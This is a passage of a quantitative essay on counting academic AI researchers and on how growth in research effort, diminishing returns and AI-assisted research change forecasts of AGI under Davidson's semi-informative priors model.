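Counts of authors avoid that assumption because they classify people by what they publish. Akcigit and colleagues' data include 42,000 American researchers. In 2019, 32% were in higher education, so about 13,400 were at universities if all 42,000 were still working. The central case for 2020 gives 1,713 researchers with doctorates and 3,850 students, or about 5,600 people. Setting every input to its high value gives about 11,200.

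The author count is more than twice the central estimate, but it also covers related fields and people who no longer publish. Some of the 42,000 had probably stopped working by 2019, so 13,400 is an upper limit. Still, a gap this large suggests that the central doctorate series is too narrow for a forecaster who wants to count everyone publishing mainly on AI and closely related subjects.

The worldwide count by Jurowetzki and colleagues is harder to use. If a tenth of its 54,113 researchers outside industry were in North America, they would number about 5,400, already three times the inventory's stock for 2020. The count includes some students and probably many scientists from other fields who had published a few papers that used AI.

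A closer check would be to count the academic authors in North America who published at least two AI papers in a three-year period, using the same definition of AI as for the dissertations. If 80% of researchers with doctorates and half of the students published that often, the central case would predict about 3,300 authors for 2020. Repeating the count for several periods would also test the growth rate, which a constant error in the definition would not affect.

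### Double counting and industry

A graduate who becomes a professor appears in both the degree count and the faculty count. The inventory counts each doctorate as an entry into a stock that already includes professors, so adding a separate faculty count of 750 to 1,200 would inflate the 2025 stock by 29% to 47%. The faculty count is better used to check the inventory or to replace part of it.

Someone's years as a student and later years as a professor are different researcher-years, so both belong in the total. The two overlap slightly in the year of graduation, because the example counts new researchers for that whole year and also counts them as students. Counting new researchers for only half of that year would lower the 2025 figure by about 1.5%.

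To keep universities and companies apart, a forecaster can run two inventories and record each move in both:

*A*(*t*) = (1 − *x* − *m*) *A*(*t* − 1) + *a* *D*(*t*) + *v* *B*(*t* − 1)

*B*(*t*) = (1 − *y* − *v*) *B*(*t* − 1) + *b* *D*(*t*) + *m* *A*(*t* − 1) + *H*(*t*).

*A* is the number of academic researchers and *B* is the number of company researchers. Each year a share *m* of academics moves to companies and a share *v* of company researchers moves to universities, while shares *x* and *y*, respectively, leave research altogether. *b* is the share of new graduates who start research jobs in companies, and *H* is the number of company researchers hired without an AI doctorate. A professor who leaves for a company lowers *A* by one and raises *B* by one, so the total stays the same. In the simpler formula, *d* includes these moves, so applying it to academia and industry combined would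 wrongly remove people who only changed employers.

Professors who also hold company posts should count toward both stocks in proportion to their working time. Someone who spends half the week in each job counts as half in *A* and half in *B*, and the time they spend on research in each job then determines their researcher-years.

Federal data give a first estimate of how many doctorate holders in industry do research. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* shows that 22,150 of 36,350 employed people with computing doctorates had research and development among their top two activities in 2023. Outside four-year institutions, the figure was 13,950 of 23,950, or 58%, most of them in companies.

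At that rate, companies gain at least as many new researchers as universities. If 60% of the 850 AI graduates a year in the example go to companies and 58% of those do research, companies gain about 296 researchers a year, compared with 255 for universities. But the federal definition of research and development includes the experimental development of products, and a second activity may take only a few hours a week. The 58% is also an average for all of computing, and the share may be higher in AI.

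## How the series changes forecasts of AGI

One way to forecast AGI is to treat all past research as a series of failed attempts to build it. Each failure makes the next attempt seem slightly less likely to succeed, but researchers make more attempts each year as the field grows. A measure of research effort over time can provide both the number of past attempts and the rate of new ones.

### Learning from repeated failure

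Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, built a model of this kind in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He also requires AGI to cost no more than a human would for the same work. The model starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of an event when the only evidence is how often it has happened before. The rule assumes that every year of research has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI, and that a forecaster initially considers all values of *p* equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). Davidson counts 64 failed years between 1956, the usual date for the start of the field, and 2020. The rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

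He rejects that figure because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. His own version lets the forecaster choose the chance for the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability. If it is 1/*γ*, the expected chance after *n* failures is

E(*p*) = 1 / (*γ* + *n*/*α*).

The number *α* controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson usually sets it to 1.

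His central first-trial probability is 1/300. Someone who held that view in 1956 would have expected a 25% chance of AGI within a century and a 50% chance within about three centuries. He considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable and calls the evidence fairly weak. Part of that evidence is a list of 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years.

After 64 failures, the chance for the next year falls from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance that the following 16 years also fail is

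363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, or 95.8%,

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives 1.5%, and 1/100 gives 8.9%.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a sequence of independent trials. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that AGI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson defends the model by arguing that the trials need not be real and are instead a way to build a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will take. He also argues that the chosen inputs affect the results far more than the shape of that distribution.

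A more serious limitation is that the model doesn't account for how good AI systems have become. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the count of failures rises to 70 and the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to 2.6%, even though AI improved greatly in those six years. Davidson intended the result only as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using evidence about actual progress.

### The researcher-year version

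Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. If that total grows at a steady rate *g*, each year contains ln(1 + *g*) / ln(1.01) trials, or about four at 4.3% growth and about ten at 11%.

He sets the first-trial probability for these smaller trials by asking how fast a typical research field grows. His main answer is 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in American research and development from 1930 to 2014. If AI had grown at that rate, the forecast should be the same as with calendar years. In the central case, this gives

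chance of AGI by 2036 = 16*k* / (299 + 80*k*), where *k* = ln(1 + *g*) / ln(1.043).

At 11% growth, *k* is about 2.5 and the chance is about 8%, nearly twice the calendar figure. The increase is smaller than 2.5-fold because faster past growth also means more failed trials before 2020. Davidson's published results range from 3.2% at 3% growth to 11% at 21% growth.

Davidson's choice of a typical growth rate is also debatable. In the National Science Foundation figures that Muehlhauser and Sinick reproduce, the number of people with doctorates in American science and engineering jobs grew 3.8% a year, close to Davidson's 4.3%. But some fields grew much faster, and a typical rate of 8.6% lowers his central estimate from 8% to 5.1%.

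Davidson found no direct source for the average growth in the number of AI researchers, so he took his 11% from the 2019 AI Index, in which peer-reviewed AI papers rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in twenty years, or 11.4% a year. He lists several alternatives. Attendance at the largest conferences grew 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, while AI publications in OECD data grew 9% a year from 1980 to 2019 but only 3% a year in the last ten of those years. Two other estimates assume that there were ten researchers in 1956. Growth would then have averaged 13% a year if the field had reached 22,400 researchers, the number of people who published in 2019, or 17% if it had reached 200,000, a Chinese company's estimate.

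Paper counts grow faster than the number of researchers if each person writes more papers, and conference attendance includes recruiters and people who are merely curious. Counts of doctorates and faculty avoid both problems, but they cover only part of the world.

In a third version, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. This raises the central estimate to 15%. After averaging the versions and allowing that AGI may be impossible, he arrives at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

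### Growth rates from doctorates and faculty

A simpler version counts each researcher-year as one attempt, so it shows more directly how growth in effort affects a forecast. Let *R* be the effort so far, *R*′ the effort by some future date, and *v* the weight of the forecaster's initial view, measured in researcher-years. The cancellation used for calendar years then gives

chance of no success while effort grows from *R* to *R*′ ≈ (*R* + *v*) / (*R*′ + *v*).

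The weight *v* is also the amount of cumulative effort by which the forecaster would have given even odds of success before any research began. Setting *v* equal to *R* means that the field has now reached that point without succeeding. If cumulative effort then grows 5% a year for twenty years, it reaches 2.65 times its present level, and the chance of success over that period is 1 − 2/3.65, or about 45%. If it grows 11% a year, it reaches about eight times its present level, and the chance is 78%.

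The growth rates measured from doctorates and faculty mostly fall between these two or below them. They describe yearly effort, but cumulative effort can grow at a different rate. In the worked total for the United States and Canada, researchers had done about 63,000 researcher-years of work by 2025 and were adding about 4,100 a year. The last column below is calculated from those figures, with the yearly amount growing over time.

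| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Chance in 20 years if cumulative effort grows at this rate | Chance in 20 years if yearly effort does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors in all of computing, 1989–2007 | 3.1% | 30% | 48% |
| Research time of academics with AI doctorates, 1976–2025 | 5.5% | 49% | 54% |
| All academic AI effort, 1976–2025 | 7.1% | 60% | 59% |
| Research time of AI doctoral students, 1976–2025 | 8.2% | 66% | 62% |
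| AI papers, from the 2019 AI Index | 11.4% | 79% | 71% |

The choice of growth rate matters less in the last column, where the range is 23 percentage points instead of 49. Even if yearly effort stayed at 4,100, another twenty years would more than double the total and give a 39% chance of success. A forecaster who applies the growth rate of professors directly to the cumulative total gets 30%, less than the chance with no growth. This forecaster wrongly assumes that effort has grown at 3.1% throughout, when much of the total is recent.

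Each of these percentages depends on *v*, which cannot be estimated from academic records, so none is a forecast by itself. With yearly effort growing 7.1%, the chance is 59% if *v* equals *R*, but 21% if *v* is ten times *R*. Changing *v* can therefore affect the result more than switching from the slowest growth rate in the table to the fastest.

Davidson's own version can also use these growth rates, if we assume they hold from 1956. The papers' 11.4% gives an 8.1% chance of AGI by 2036, the students' 8.2% gives 6.7%, and the professors' 3.1% gives 3.2%. Using the students' rate instead of the papers' lowers his estimate by 1.4 percentage points. The professors' rate brings it below the calendar-year estimate, because the number of professors grew more slowly than the number of researchers in a typical field.

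### Constant and changing undercounts

If a series misses half of all AI research in every year, *R* and *R*′ are both half their true size. If the forecaster sets *v* equal to the measured *R*, *v* is also halved, and the result stays the same. Davidson's version is also unaffected because it uses only percentage growth.

The error no longer cancels if *v* comes from another source, such as the number of researcher-years that a comparable scientific project took. If *v* is fixed at 63,000 and the series records half the effort, the chance falls from 59% to 49%. Many uncertainties about *v* would change the chance by more than this.

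An undercount that changes over time harms a forecast more than a constant one because it looks like a change in growth. In Stanford HAI's data for 2010 to 2022, the number of new AI doctorates with known jobs grew 7.4% a year, while the number taking academic jobs grew 0.8% a year. The chance of AGI within twenty years is 60% if yearly research effort grows at the first rate and 41% if it grows at the second.

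Falling participation in the Taulbee Survey has a similar effect. Since 2008, computing doctorates have grown about 3.9% a year in federal records and 0.9% in the Taulbee totals, although different definitions account for part of that gap. The AGI forecast gives a 50% chance with the federal growth rate and 42% with the Taulbee rate.

### Are more researchers more attempts?

The simple formula assumes that 1,000 people working for a year make as many attempts as 100 people working for ten years. One reason to think so is the idea, cited by Douglas and Verstyuk, that scientists make discoveries at a roughly constant rate, so twice as many scientists produce twice as many ideas. Another is that people can pursue different approaches at once, which helps when no one knows which will work.

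Davidson considers this unit unreasonable over long periods. When effort grows exponentially, the simple formula concentrates much of the probability in a fairly short span of years, which is hard to justify if you have little idea how difficult AGI is. At 11% growth, the formula's chance of success also eventually settles at about 10% a year and stays there, even after a thousand years of failure.

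His preferred unit follows from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the speed of progress is

d*A*/d*t* = *δLA*^*φ*.

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. If *φ* is positive, earlier progress makes later research easier. If it is negative, ideas become harder to find. Over the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a fairly constant rate, which suggests that *φ* is below 1. In that case, adding up progress over time gives

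*A* = [(1 − *φ*)*δR*]^(1/(1 − *φ*)).

Each 1% increase in cumulative effort therefore raises *A* by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% when *φ* is 0.5. If equal percentage gains in technology are equally likely to produce AGI, so are equal percentage gains in effort. The hundredth researcher-year then adds far more to the chance of AGI than the hundred-thousandth. The assumption about technology is a judgement about how little anyone knows, and the history of research cannot confirm it.

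Some evidence also suggests that output per researcher has fallen across science. Muehlhauser and Sinick cite fewer patents per researcher, longer training, more co-authors per paper and longer reference lists. The last three are indirect evidence, since a large team may do work that nobody could do alone. But they are consistent with researchers needing more time to learn what is already known before adding to it.

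Another reason to give each additional researcher less weight is that two groups may test the same idea, especially if companies keep their results secret. Larger groups also spend more time on coordination. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a team of ten does not produce ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person.

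Some steps also have to follow one another. If a project needs five month-long experiments, each designed from the result of the one before, it takes five months however many people join. Extra people can test more variants each month, which may avoid a wasted step. Davidson acknowledges that his 1% unit leaves out the advantage of spreading research over more time.

He tested models in which researchers must reach several milestones in order. Success was much less likely in the early years than in the ordinary model, but after a few decades the yearly chances were within a factor of two of each other. By then, a forecaster who doesn't know how many milestones remain has to allow for the possibility that only one is left. Requiring milestones in order therefore matters most to forecasters who have evidence about which ones remain.

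### Estimates from measured inputs

A forecaster can allow for diminishing returns by replacing the number of researchers *L* with *L*^*λ*, where *λ* is less than 1. If *λ* is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the effective effort. Recent work relating AI progress to measured inputs suggests possible values for *λ*.

Douglas and Verstyuk use a production function, a formula that economists use to relate inputs to output:

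*Y* = *AK*^*α*·*L*^(1 − *α*).

*Y* is a measure of AI progress, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* is now a general productivity factor. They calculated *α* from the share of income that American research organisations spend on pay, rather than fitting it to the progress data. That share is about 80%, so the exponent is 0.8 on labour and 0.2 on computing power. With an exponent of 0.2, the two-year doubling of computing power would by itself produce the ten-year doubling of papers and patents.

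The formula explains 88% of the variation in papers and 93% of the variation in patents. Some of this fit is to be expected, because any two series that grow steadily for decades tend to match well. The formula also explains 73% of the variation in an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of AI tasks and datasets. Performance on such benchmarks has doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the formula predicts.

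They suggest that a growing share of computing power has gone to AI. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Their labour data may also be partly responsible, because *L* is the number of Americans in computing occupations, not the number of AI researchers. AI's share of classified computing doctorates roughly doubled between 2008–2011 and 2022–23. If AI's share of computing workers also doubled, the formula would predict 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much output at the end of that period. An AI doctorate series could therefore improve the labour figure, which is the weakest input in the calculation.

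Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Labour can come from humans or AI systems, and computing power is what researchers use for experiments. The exponent on labour is below 1, which reflects the idea that researchers cannot tell which ideas work without testing them in experiments.

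The table applies both exponents to the earlier example, in which *v* equals *R* and cumulative effort grows for twenty years. With steady growth, effective effort is multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*λ* each year.

| Exponent on researchers | Chance at 5% growth | Chance at 11% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 37% | 68% |
| 0.55 | 26% | 52% |

These results hold computing power fixed to isolate the effect of researchers, so they are not complete forecasts. An exponent of 0.55 lowers the chance at 11% growth to about what the unadjusted formula gives at 6%. Yearly academic effort grew 22-fold between 1976–80 and 2021–25, but with this exponent effective effort grew only about 5.5-fold. The early decades therefore make up a larger share of the total, and poor data from the 1970s affect it more.

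Davidson, by contrast, compares growth in AI with growth in a typical research field, so the exponent cancels out if it is the same for both. The dispute over diminishing returns therefore changes his estimate only if they are stronger or weaker in AI than elsewhere.

### Research done by AI systems

All these calculations count people, but AI systems now do part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on how much this matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

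METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. On the main benchmark index, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

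Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli also disputes the 80%, arguing that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and that accounting for that increase brings AI's share below 50%.

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take perhaps ten times as much research labour. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, labour has an exponent of 0.5 and must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the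 human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. With an exponent of 0.55, the range of four to nine would fall to about 3.5 to 7.4, and with Douglas and Verstyuk's 0.8 it would fall to 2.4 to 3.9.

A count of doctorates or professors includes none of this extra labour. Multiplying the headcount by ten would not be right either, because Cotra means that each researcher works as if time ran ten times faster, not that there are ten times as many researchers. If *n* people working side by side achieve only as much as one person working *n*^0.5 times as fast, matching a tenfold speed-up would take a hundred times as many people. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same acceleration.

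AI systems also speed up some kinds of research more than others. In a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, a commenter considers a researcher who spends half their time coding and whose other work has to keep pace with it. Even instant coding would at most double that researcher's output. METR's later tests found similar unevenness. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI system may therefore replace many hours of programming without adding anything like a researcher who can choose what to study.

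A forecaster can include AI labour by multiplying each year's human effort by a factor *u*, which stays near 1 until AI systems make a real difference. If *u* is 2 from 2026 on, academic effort otherwise grows 7.1% a year, and *v* equals *R*, the chance of success within twenty years rises from 59% to 74%. If *u* is 10 instead, the chance rises to 94%. Applying Cotra's estimate to everyone would be a mistake, since it describes one company with unreleased models and far more computing power than a university department. Even setting *u* to 2 raises the chance by more than replacing the doctoral growth rate with the rate from papers does.
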